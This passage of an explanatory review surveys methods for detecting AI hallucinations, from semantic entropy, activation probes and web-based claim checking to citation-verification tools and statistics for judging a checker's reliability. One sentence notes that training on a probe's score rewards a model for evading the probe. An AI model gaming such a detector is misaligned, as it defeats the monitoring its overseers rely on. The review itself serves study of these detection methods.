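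The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which the answers agreed. Their count of such errors is more informative. On science questions, errors that varied between answers became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Comparing repeated answers therefore misses a larger share of the bigger models' errors.

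In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the bank BNY (2026) found something similar in newer models. Their tests include financial summaries and handwritten cheques. Depending on the test, all the sampled answers fell into one meaning group for between 39 and 99 percent of the questions that produced a hallucination, so the entropy was 0. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy did no better than chance on four of seven tests and scored about 0.62 on the other three.

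These results probably overstate the weakness of repeated sampling. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical measure of similarity instead of checking whether they implied each other, and such a measure can group two sentences that differ only in an amount of money. They also tried a version of entropy that uses the similarity scores directly, without forming groups. It scored 0.75 on the financial summaries and 0.77 on the cheques, compared with 0.49 and 0.50 for the grouped version, so the grouping evidently hid useful differences between the answers. The tests were also small, with 30 to 200 examples each.

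Another clue is the probability the model assigned to each token as it wrote. A low probability, or several candidate tokens with similar probabilities, suggests uncertainty even if the final answers agree. Pawar and colleagues combined this information across the repeated answers and reached 0.81 on the cheques and 0.75 on a set of reading questions where semantic entropy did no better than chance. But among hallucinations whose answers all fell into one group, 21 to 56 percent, depending on the test, scored as more certain than a typical correct answer.

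Detectors can also use token probabilities from a single answer, which takes much less computation than generating several answers. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) describes such a detector for short answers and notes that it may flag uncertainty about style, especially at the start of an answer, and miss falsehoods that the model learned firmly in training.

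### Questioning by another model

Asking a model the same question again won't reveal an error that it repeats, but asking a different question might. The simplest is to ask whether the text contains a hallucination. *HalluClean* (Zhao and Zhang, 2026) compares this direct question with a series of three prompts that tell the model to plan how to check the text, carry out the plan and then give a verdict. The model receives no outside sources.

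With GPT-3.5, the three prompts raised accuracy from 64 to 87 percent at deciding whether two texts contradicted each other, but only from 59 to 67 percent at judging answers to factual questions. With the stronger DeepSeek-V3, accuracy on factual questions barely rose, from 70.3 to 70.5 percent, while accuracy on contradictions still rose by 13 points. A model can find conflicting dates by reasoning carefully about the two texts, but when it judges a factual answer, reasoning can't supply a date it never learned.

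*Cross-examination* looks for contradictions that may appear when a model doesn't know a fact. An examining model asks the model that wrote a claim indirect questions about it. If the claim is that the tramway opened in 1901, the examiner might ask how old the line was when the city electrified it, then separately ask for the year of electrification. If the replies don't fit the claim, the examiner rejects it. This takes several exchanges per claim, and it fails if the model's false beliefs are consistent with each other. The biography test gives the indirect approach some support, since questions that didn't reveal the claim detected errors better than asking whether the claim was true. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended into a form of cross-examination by using rephrased or counterfactual questions.

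In *multi-agent debate*, several models, or copies of one model, answer the same question. Each then reads the others' answers and revises its own. After a fixed number of rounds, the system takes the majority answer or treats continued disagreement as a warning. Three models that answer once and revise twice produce nine answers in total, and the prompts grow longer with each round.

A debate should be compared with a majority vote among independent answers, as well as with a single answer. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time and its errors are independent. A majority of nine answers is then right 73 percent of the time. A debate that reached 70 percent would be ten points better than a single answer but worse than a vote that took no more computation. Voting lowers accuracy when the model is usually wrong. If it is right only 40 percent of the time,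 the majority of nine is right just 27 percent of the time. An argument could in principle persuade a mistaken majority to change its mind, but the majority could equally persuade the one debater who was right.

Copies of one model are also likely to share its self-consistent errors, and when they do, there is no disagreement for a vote or debate to reveal. Using different models is more promising. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen's error was self-consistent. The extent to which checkers share the errors of the models they check matters for every kind of checker.

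### How to train a probe

The remaining method examines how the model processes the text. While a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token at each of its layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate a property of the text, such as whether it is likely to be false. Training a probe to detect falsehood requires many examples already labelled true or false.

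In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a probe that flags invented names, dates and references as a model writes them. They had models write long answers, with as many specific details as possible, to prompts drawn from a set of more than 20,000 about specialist topics, famous people, court cases and scholarly references. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out each *entity* (a name, date, place, reference or similar item) and searched the web for evidence. An entity counted as a hallucination if Claude found it unsupported or found too little information to decide.

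A probe trained this way needs sources only while the researchers prepare the labels. Those labels contain errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 percent. The researchers also inserted 904 errors into Wikipedia passages, and Claude caught 81 percent of them but wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged entities.

The probe itself is a short formula. For token i it computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

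where h is the token's list of activations at a layer near the end of the model, w is a list of weights with one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until hallucinated entities score high and supported ones score low.

The whole phrase "born in 2002" may be labeled "hallucinated" even though perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Training therefore starts by using the scores of all tokens, then gradually gives more weight to the highest-scoring token in each phrase. When the probe is in use, it also takes the highest token score as the score for the whole entity.

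This simple version leaves the model's writing unchanged and adds almost no computation. Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version that adds a small set of adjustable weights to the model. It detects more errors but can alter what the model writes, so they recommend a KL penalty to limit this change. With a suitable penalty, the smaller of their two main models wrote almost as before, and detection remained nearly as good.

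### What probes detect and miss

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 and the stronger probe 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy adapted to long text. The stronger probe did equally well on medical prompts, which were not in its training data, and reached 0.98 on short trivia questions.

The stronger probe caught 72 percent of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct ones. In an answer with 100 entities, 20 of them false, it would catch about 14 of the false ones, miss about six and wrongly flag eight correct ones. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes in the test may be errors in Claude's labels, but the test can't distinguish the two.

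Farquhar and colleagues found the opposite ranking a year earlier. Their classifier of activations averaged 0.69, against 0.79 for semantic entropy, and it did worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. They trained it on a few hundred short answers from each set, while Obeso and colleagues used about 25,000 examples, including long ones. Answer length also matters. When the smaller Llama model answered trivia questions, the simple probe scored 0.92 and semantic entropy 0.91. The probe had a large advantage only on long answers. Probes trained only on short answers lost about 0.10 on long ones.

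Probes are also better at detecting self-consistent errors. On the same sets where semantic entropy scored 0.36 to 0.54, probes that Tan and colleagues trained on matching questions scored 0.75 to 0.86. Adding a probe that used a second model's activations raised the scores to 0.81 to 0.93. Every probe still did worse on these errors than on varying ones, seemingly because a firmly learned falsehood leaves a weaker trace in the activations than a guess does.

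Obeso and colleagues name another gap, which is that a false sentence may contain no invented entity to flag. For example, it can connect a real engineer with a real tramway that he had no part in building. Their probe sometimes flags longer false phrases, and it predicted wrong answers to mathematics problems reasonably well, so it may respond to more than invented names. But they don't claim that it detects false relationships reliably.

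They also tried stopping an answer as soon as the probe scored any token too high and replacing it with "I don't know". Without this rule, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 percent of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30 percent of those right. The rule raised the share of attempted answers that were correct, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully meant losing about half of the correct answers, which they consider impractical for everyday use. Because a probe takes little compute to run, developers can also use its score as a reward in training, but this also rewards the model for evading the probe.

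*Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an article from the Canadian AI institute Mila, reports that activity in a model's middle layers can predict a hallucination even earlier, before the model writes anything, and that suppressing parts of this activity reduces false content. The article calls the method ready for deployment but gives no error rates to compare with those of Obeso and colleagues.

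Activations are available to a model's developer and to anyone who runs an openly available model, but companies that sell access to closed models usually don't provide them. Obeso and colleagues passed one model's text through another and found that the second model's probe usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04. An open model could therefore partly make up for the missing activations by checking a closed model's answers, though it would have to process them again. But all their probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise some true statements. This approach may therefore work least well on the most capable closed models.

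### Choosing a method

The right choice depends first on what access the user has, and then on which errors would do the most harm.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Errors it can detect | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Text only | About ten extra short answers per question; up to 18 per claim in a long text | Guesses that change from one attempt to the next | Falsehoods the model repeats every time |
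| Token probabilities | A probability for each token | Very little for a single answer | Words the model was unsure of | Confident falsehoods |
| Questioning by a model | Text only | Three prompts for a structured check; many more for cross-examination or debate | Contradictions and faulty reasoning | Facts the questioning model doesn't know, and errors it shares |
| Probe | Activations of the writing model, or of an open model that processes its text | Expensive labels once, then very little | Invented names, dates and references, including some that the model repeats | False relationships between real things, and some firmly learned errors |

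## Checking claims and references against sources

A falsehood that a model repeats every time can pass most of the tests described so far, because they use only information already contained in some model. To catch it reliably, a checker has to compare the answer with sources outside the models, such as web pages, scholarly papers or a database. The checker can look up the answer's claims or its references.

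### Splitting an answer into claims

A sentence can be partly true, so a checker first splits the answer into claims it can judge one at a time. FActScore, a 2023 method for scoring biographies, split each biography into short statements, each with one piece of information, and compared them with Wikipedia. In 2024, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) kept FActScore's splitting instructions almost unchanged but searched Google for evidence.

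*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found several faults in how FActScore and SAFE split text into claims. FActScore left pronouns in place, so one claim from a biography began "His notable film credits include", which is useless as a search query. SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from a text about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. A correct answer about the museum therefore earns credit several times for much the same fact. SAFE also extracted "I am 1000% better", which no source could confirm.

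Some sentences lose their meaning when a checker splits them into smaller claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for clear misconduct. Confirming that the impeachment took place doesn't establish whether it set that precedent.

VeriScore extracts only claims about a single event or state, together with the details of time or place that identify it. It ignores advice, opinion and fiction. The model that extracts the claims also receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace "he" with a name. In 360 comparisons, annotators preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's only 26 times. The number of claims depends heavily on the kind of writing. GPT-4's biographies had about two checkable claims per sentence, while its short stories had about three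 per hundred sentences.

A checker can also reduce each claim to a subject, a relation and an object. According to the online overview *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, a 2024 system that used this method with three possible verdicts beat coarser methods by 4 to 9 points.

### Finding evidence

VeriScore submits each claim to Google unchanged and keeps the title, link and snippet (the few lines of text under a link) of up to ten results. SAFE has a model write five queries, reading the results of each before writing the next. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of chat models, uses a checker that also searches up to five times, but a model decides after each search whether it has enough evidence, and the checker then opens the pages.

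Opening the source pages is worthwhile because a snippet may leave out the sentence that settles the question. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE can reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an ambiguous snippet seems to support it. Reading further down the list of snippets helps less and less. Song and colleagues' annotators found the first search result informative 36 percent of the time and the last one 13 percent.

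The developer also has to decide which documents to trust. A checker that reads only the top search results relies on the search engine's ranking, but a highly ranked page can be unreliable. Using only Wikipedia, as FActScore did, avoids many bad pages but leaves most questions about local tramways unanswered. *Facts&Evidence* (2025) describes a tool that labels each piece of evidence by source type and lets the reader exclude whole types. Excluding a type can change a verdict, so the reader needs to know which sources the checker used.

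### Supported, contradicted or undecided

A language model then reads the claim with its evidence and gives a verdict. VeriScore counts a claim as supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicts none of it. A claim is contradicted if the evidence goes against at least one part, and undecided if some part has no evidence either way or the sources disagree about that part.

Song and colleagues had annotators apply these definitions to 320 claims. The annotators judged 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 undecided. Factual precision is 55 percent if undecided claims count as failures and 95 percent if they are left out. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore combines them with undecided claims under the label "unsupported". Most unsupported claims in this sample were therefore ones for which the search had found too little evidence.

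Whether the lack of a source counts against a claim depends on what the claim is about. If a model writes that a president resigned yesterday and no news site mentions it, the claim is probably false. But a claim about the colour of a tramcar in 1920 could be true even if the information appears nowhere online.

The last step combines the verdicts into a score. Factual precision alone would favour an answer that made one safe claim and stopped, so VeriScore also rewards answers for saying enough. If an answer makes C claims, S of them are supported, and K is the number expected for the subject, then

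P = S / C,  R = min(S / K, 1),  F1@K = 2PR / (P + R).

With K set to 10, an answer with seven supported claims out of ten scores 0.70, an answer whose only claim is supported scores 0.18, and an answer with no supported claims scores 0. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the models' answers on a subject, so a model's score depends partly on which other models are tested.

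Later work has kept most of this design. *VeriFastScore* (2025) was designed to make the procedure faster and keeps its definition of a checkable claim. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5 and sets K to the median number of supported claims rather than of all claims. Developers can also use such a score as a training reward.

### Looking up a reference

The first step in checking a reference is to find out whether the cited document exists. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) recommends looking up the reference's details in an index of real publications instead of asking a model whether the document exists. Expert readers don't reliably catch fabricated references. The paper recounts that GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and confirmed 100 hallucinated citations in more than fifty of them, even though three to five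 reviewers had approved each paper.

The checker first separates the reference into title, authors, year, place of publication and, if there is one, a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). It then searches for a matching record. *CheckIfExist* (2026) presents an open-source tool that queries several scholarly databases, since none of them is complete. *HalluCiteChecker* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) describes a tool that works offline and checks a paper in seconds on an ordinary laptop.

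Once a checker has found a similar record, it needs a rule for how much the reference may differ from it. Under *CiteAudit*'s strict definition, one wrong author is enough to make a reference hallucinated. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which checked candidate references in 2,950 papers by hand, used a more lenient rule. It counted a reference as hallucinated if no corresponding paper could be found, or if the nearest one differed in at least two key details, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers. It also watched for searches that returned only the paper containing the reference. An invented title appears online once someone has cited it, so finding the title in a web search doesn't show that the cited paper exists.

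In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on 104 references they had checked by hand. Of these, 71 were sound and 33 had a problem, ranging from a wrong author or DOI to a source that nobody could verify. The last column of the table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of each tool's flags that were correct.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) | Flags that were correct |
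|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

Even the best tool was wrong in nearly half of its flags. Badalova and Mayr mention errors in extracting references from PDF files, gaps in the databases and limits on how often a program may query them. The sample is small, and 65 of its references come from a single document, so the tools could easily rank differently on other papers.

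False alarms would be a larger problem in ordinary papers, where bad references are much rarer than in this test. Badalova and Mayr cite an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central, a large collection of biomedical papers, were hallucinated in 2025. If Hallucinator performed as it did in the test, then among 10,000 references from that collection it would find about 24 of the 27 hallucinated ones and wrongly flag about 3,900 others.

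Zhao and colleagues could avoid this problem because they wanted only a total. They counted the titles missing from the scholarly indexes and subtracted the share that was already missing before language models were widely used. This estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones. In an audit published in The Lancet, Topaz and colleagues looked for individual fabricated references. They flagged a reference only if its identifier led to a record that didn't match it and its title was missing from the major databases. After further filtering and checks by hand, they found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers from 2023 and one of every 277 from early 2026.

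*CiteAnchor* (2026) reports that two large conferences, ICLR 2026 and NeurIPS 2026, checked references automatically and passed the flagged ones to human reviewers. It argues that a tool should explain each flag and supply the records it found, so that a reviewer can check the decision. Reviewers would need this information, given the error rates in the table.

### Opening the source

Checking that a source exists requires finding a matching record, but checking that it supports a claim also requires opening the document, finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the claim. Fan and colleagues' checker typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF after each search and divides the text into blocks. It then selects the blocks closest in meaning to the claim, up to about 1,500 words, and gives them to a language model. If the selection misses the right paragraph, the checker can wrongly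 conclude that the source doesn't support the claim.

The model gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, an answer describes the question set SimpleQA as covering "time-sensitive knowledge" and cites the correct paper with the correct details. But according to that paper, the answers to SimpleQA's questions must not change over time. The reference passes but the content fails, so the claim counts as hallucinated. The checker also marks technical failures separately, so a page that didn't load doesn't count as evidence against a claim.

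A source can support a sentence and still be wrong, so the last step is to judge the source. A person would ask who published it, how the author could know, and whether a better source disagrees. FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore have no separate step for this and rely on Wikipedia or Google to supply trustworthy sources.

### The tramway answer, checked

The ten-sentence answer about a city's tramways makes seven true claims and three false ones. Suppose one of the false claims is that the line opened in 1903, a date from a popular guidebook, when it opened in 1901. The checker searches for evidence on all ten claims. It finds support for six of the true ones but nothing on the seventh, which appears only in a paywalled history article. A museum page contradicts one of the false claims, and the search finds nothing about another. The checker marks the third, the 1903 date, as supported because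 several tourist sites have copied the guidebook.

The checker therefore finds seven claims supported, one contradicted and two undecided. If undecided claims count as failures, the checker gives the answer a factual precision of 70 percent. This happens to be correct, because the true claim it failed to support cancels out the false one it accepted. But anyone who used the verdicts to edit the answer would delete a true sentence and keep the wrong date.

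The checker then looks up the eight references and finds no record of three. It finds the other five, although one has the wrong year, so a rule requiring every detail to match would flag that one too. It opens all five and finds that two support their sentences and two don't. The fifth is the history article. Its full text supports the sentence, but the checker can read only the abstract, so "undecided" is the right verdict.

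One of the two supporting sources is the guidebook, so the sentence about 1903 has a real reference that agrees with it and also passes the claim check. The checker can catch this error only by judging the guidebook unreliable, for example after finding the tram company's own announcement from 1901.

### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test whether models that can search the web still make such mistakes. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Every question includes an instruction to give references for factual claims.

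To limit costs, the researchers used 100 of the opening questions in each of the three subjects outside programming and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model and subject. They judged each programming answer as a whole, counting it as a hallucination if it included even one invented software package or call to a function that doesn't exist. Across all four subjects, web search lowered Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate from 60.0 to 30.2 percent.

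For research questions, they also report reference errors and unsupported content separately:

| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Many of these claims have both problems. Subtracting the first column from the last leaves the claims whose reference is correct but whose content that source doesn't support. For Opus 4.5, their share fell by half with web search, from 45.4 to 22.6 percent of all claims. For GPT-5.2-thinking, it barely changed, from 47.2 to 46.2 percent, even though the model gave far fewer bad references once it could search.

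Search fixes references more easily than claims about what a document says, because a single result usually contains everything a reference needs. The model can copy the title, authors and link without reading the document. To describe the contents correctly, it has to open the document, find the right passage and avoid adding details. Fan and colleagues suggest that a similar difference arises in training, since a paper's title appears on many web pages but its finer details appear only in the full text. They add that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open directly from the links they retrieved. Claude cited more encyclopedic sources than GPT did, which may explain part of the gap between the two.

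Search didn't always help. GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucination rate on legal questions rose slightly with search, from 33.5 to 35.6 percent, and Opus 4.5's rate on programming questions rose from 25.7 to 29.0 percent. Outside programming, errors tended to increase over a conversation, apparently because a model treats its earlier answers as reliable. Depending on the model, 3 to 20 percent of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared in later turns.

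These rates depend on an automatic judge, so Fan and colleagues checked it by having two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The judge agreed with the students' shared verdicts 97.0 percent of the time on whether a reference exists and 87.9 percent on whether its content supports the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5 and 92.5 percent of the time. The judge is less reliable on support than on existence, but not by enough to explain the fall from 83.9 to 29.5 percent. The questions are deliberately hard, and half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, so the rates shouldn't be taken as typical of everyday use.

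### Newer models and medical references

Shin, Lee and colleagues have since tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in a medRxiv preprint, which Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises. Using web search, the models wrote 270 cardiology review articles containing 8,050 references. The researchers checked these against PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found problems in 11.5 percent of GPT-5.5's references, 29.2 percent of Claude's and 29.6 percent of Gemini's. Only 0.6 percent of the problem references were pure fabrications.

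Another 77 percent were what the summary calls misattributions, in which a valid PubMed number leads to a different article. These are mainly errors in the reference, which a checker can find by comparing two titles without reading either article, although Yesil Science presents them as real papers cited for claims they don't contain. The figures therefore show that invented papers have become rare in this setting, but not how often the newer models misreport a paper they have identified correctly, which HalluHard's content column measures.

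Shin and colleagues also tested an automatic checker based on a language model, using 270 references that experts had judged. It caught 60 of the 62 problem references, including every misattribution and fabrication. Its specificity was 98.6 percent, meaning that it wrongly flagged about three of the 208 sound references. The tools that Badalova and Mayr tested did far worse, probably in part because they often had to extract references from a PDF and search for them by title, whereas a PubMed number leads straight to one record. Developers can also use this kind of lookup to reward a model for citing real sources during training.

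### Small models for the support check

Comparing a claim with a passage takes much less knowledge than answering the original question, so developers have trained small models that only estimate whether a given document supports a given claim. MiniCheck, from 2024, has 770 million parameters, and its developers trained it on artificially generated examples. According to *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, it matched GPT-4 at fact-checking for one four-hundredth of the cost.

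A saving of that size could make it affordable to check every sentence a chat service produces. But it applies only to the verdict on each claim. The system still has to extract the claims and find the documents, and a small model can't correct the error if it is given the wrong page. GPT-4 is also an old model to compare against. A newer large model may do better on difficult passages, where a claim follows only from several sentences read together.

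Since 2023, the company Vectara has used its own support-checking model, HHEM, to rank language models by how often they hallucinate. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe this work and report that models still frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text, even when given relevant documents. They also cite the limitations of existing detectors as a reason for their newer work.

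If HHEM regularly overlooks a certain kind of error, a model that makes that error ranks too high on Vectara's leaderboard. The leaderboard and the MiniCheck result each come from the people who built the detector, so neither is an independent test of these small models. An organisation that wants to use one would do well to try it first on a sample of its own documents and compare its verdicts with those of people who have read them.

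### When the sources fail

Sometimes nobody has yet published the evidence a checker needs. In February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact began asking chatbots about false claims just before it published its own articles on them. Reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim, and recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, for example, said a 2022 video of a fire in Saudi Arabia showed Tel Aviv during Iran's missile attacks. Most of the models said a fake picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane was real.

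When the reporters asked again after publication, all the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly, which suggests that at least some errors came from a lack of published evidence. But two Gemini models still classified an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II moon mission, as real, although the fact check was online. Grok corrected an invented quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but its answer also included the false claim that he was not mayor.

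OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the normal ChatGPT, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date, and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. These objections limit what the trial shows about the products most people use. But Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were presumably available, so the retest doesn't show how Gemini handles a claim that nobody has checked. Full Fact also reports 39 errors without saying how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated. Many of the cases involved pictures or video, which are harder to look up than a sentence.

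Sometimes the evidence exists, but the checker can't read it because it is behind a paywall. The abstract may confirm a study's main result but omit the dose or the number of patients mentioned in the sentence being checked. If the checker treats everything missing from the abstract as unsupported, it will penalise models for citing specialist journals and favour those that cite free web pages. It should instead report that it couldn't read the full text. Inaccessible links can also hinder evaluators. Fan and colleagues excluded Gemini with web search from HalluHard because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned.

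A false claim is hardest to catch when the cited page contains it too. Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly responded that there were no such reports, but added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. The links worked and apparently supported the statement, so it would have passed both an existence check and a support check.

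Searching for more sources may not help. A checker looking for a second source for the findings in KPMG's report would have found several trade publications, but they had all taken the findings from that report.

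## Measuring how far a checker can be trusted

In the tramway example, the checker gave the answer the right score only because two of its mistakes cancelled out, and no one could tell this from its verdicts alone. To find out how often a checker is wrong, people have to label a sample of claims true or false and compare their labels with the checker's verdicts.

### Testing on a labelled sample

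The claims should come from the kind of answers the checker will examine in use, and labellers should mark them true or false before seeing the checker's verdicts. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives three figures. *Checker recall* is the share of false claims that the checker flags, *checker precision* is the share of flagged claims that are false, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of true claims that the checker flags.

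A single agreement rate doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. If only 1 percent of claims were false, a checker that never flagged anything would agree with people 99 percent of the time while missing every false one. *JointCQ* (2025), which describes a checker that searches for evidence, reports that its verifying model agreed with people on 91.4 percent of 93 claims. With so few claims, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84 to 96 percent.

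Developers who train their own checker should test the finished copy, because the same training recipe can give different results. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports training detectors of two sizes five times each, with different random seeds. At each size, one of the five runs produced no usable output. One of the failed detectors returned nothing on all 20 examples the researchers inspected, although its error during training was similar to that of the successful runs.

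### When false claims are rare

Suppose a checker has 80 percent recall and a 5 percent false-alarm rate. Given 1,000 claims of which 100 are false, it flags 80 of the false ones and 45 of the 900 true ones. That makes 125 flags, of which 64 percent are right, and 20 missed errors. The same checker does very differently on answers with more or fewer errors:

| False claims in 1,000 | Caught | Missed | True claims flagged | Flags that are right |
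|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 60 | 35 | 87% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 64% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | about 50 | 14% |

The last row is realistic for some uses. A chart from OpenAI gives hallucination rates of 0.6 to 5.7 percent for five of its reasoning models with web browsing, depending on the model and question set. If those rates are shares of false claims, 9 to 49 percent of this checker's flags would be right. Precision measured on a test set full of errors is therefore a poor guide to the checker's precision in a service whose answers are mostly correct.

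Whether 14 percent precision is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged claims. A person reviewing them reads about seven claims to find each false one, instead of 100 without the checker. A program that deletes them all removes about six true claims for each false one.

Precision also takes much less work to measure than recall. In the example with 100 false claims, someone can measure precision by reading the 125 flagged claims. To estimate recall, they also have to read unflagged claims, because the flagged ones don't show what the checker missed. The 20 missed errors are scattered among 875 unflagged claims, so a random sample of 100 would contain only about two.

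### Setting the threshold

Many checkers produce a score, and the developer decides how high it must be before the system flags a claim. Suppose raising the threshold cuts recall from 80 to 50 percent and the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent. If 10 of 1,000 claims are false, the checker now catches five of them and wrongly flags about ten true claims. About a third of its flags are correct, up from a seventh, but it misses five false claims instead of two.

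If reading a flagged claim takes one minute and a missed error takes an hour to fix later, flagging is worthwhile whenever the claim has more than a one-in-60 chance of being false. This rule works only if the checker's score is a calibrated probability, which the developer can check on the labelled sample. The developer should choose the flagging threshold on one part of the sample and test the checker on another, because a threshold tuned to particular claims will perform better on those claims than on new ones.

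### Testing again when the model changes

The share of claims a checker flags is a poor estimate of the share that are false. In the last row of the table, it flags 5.75 percent of the claims, nearly six times the true rate. If θ is the true share of false claims, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, the flagged share is

p = θr + (1 − θ)f, and so θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

With p = 0.0575, r = 0.8 and f = 0.05, the formula gives the correct 1 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates r and f from a *calibration set*, a sample that both people and the checker have judged.

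The denominator, r − f, is a standard measure of test quality called Youden's J. It equals 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often. The smaller J is, the more an error in the flagged share shifts the corrected estimate. An error of one percentage point shifts it by 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and by 5.6 points when J is 0.18.

A checker's r and f can differ from one model to another, so a developer can't safely measure them once and use them for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this by having a larger model, Gemma 4, judge the answers of two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, the judge's J was 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.18 for Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models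 with the same error rates made the mistake worse, putting Gemma 3 21.8 points behind.

Labelling answers from each model separately helped. One method takes the accuracy people found in a sample of that model's answers and adjusts it by how much the judge's marks differ between the sample and the full set. This put Gemma 3 ahead but greatly overstated its lead, at 13.7 points. On mathematics questions, J was similar for the two models (0.64 and 0.67), yet the shared correction still reported a gap of 5.7 points when the true gap was 0.3. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and, where they are high, making a weaker claim instead of looking for a more favourable formula.

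Probes and other detectors that read a model's internal numbers may not run on a new model. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of detection methods, notes that these detectors are often tied to one architecture, layer or saved version. A checker that reads only text can be used on a new model without modification, but Fiedler's biology result shows that its error rates may change.

### Whether one AI can vouch for another

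Testing shows how often a checker fails on average, but it also matters which errors it misses. A common objection to using one AI to check another is that models learn from much the same text, so the checker may accept the same falsehoods that the writing model repeats. Its agreement would then be weak evidence that a claim is true.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used existing records to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer. Among 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. In a separate test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their errors relative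 to human ratings were also correlated.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. But random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would probably cluster on those too. Tan and colleagues reported a much lower figure, with one model repeating another's consistent errors on 9.6 percent of questions, but it isn't directly comparable because it isn't limited to questions that both models got wrong.

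Kim and colleagues then treated one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It especially overrated models from its own company. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong.

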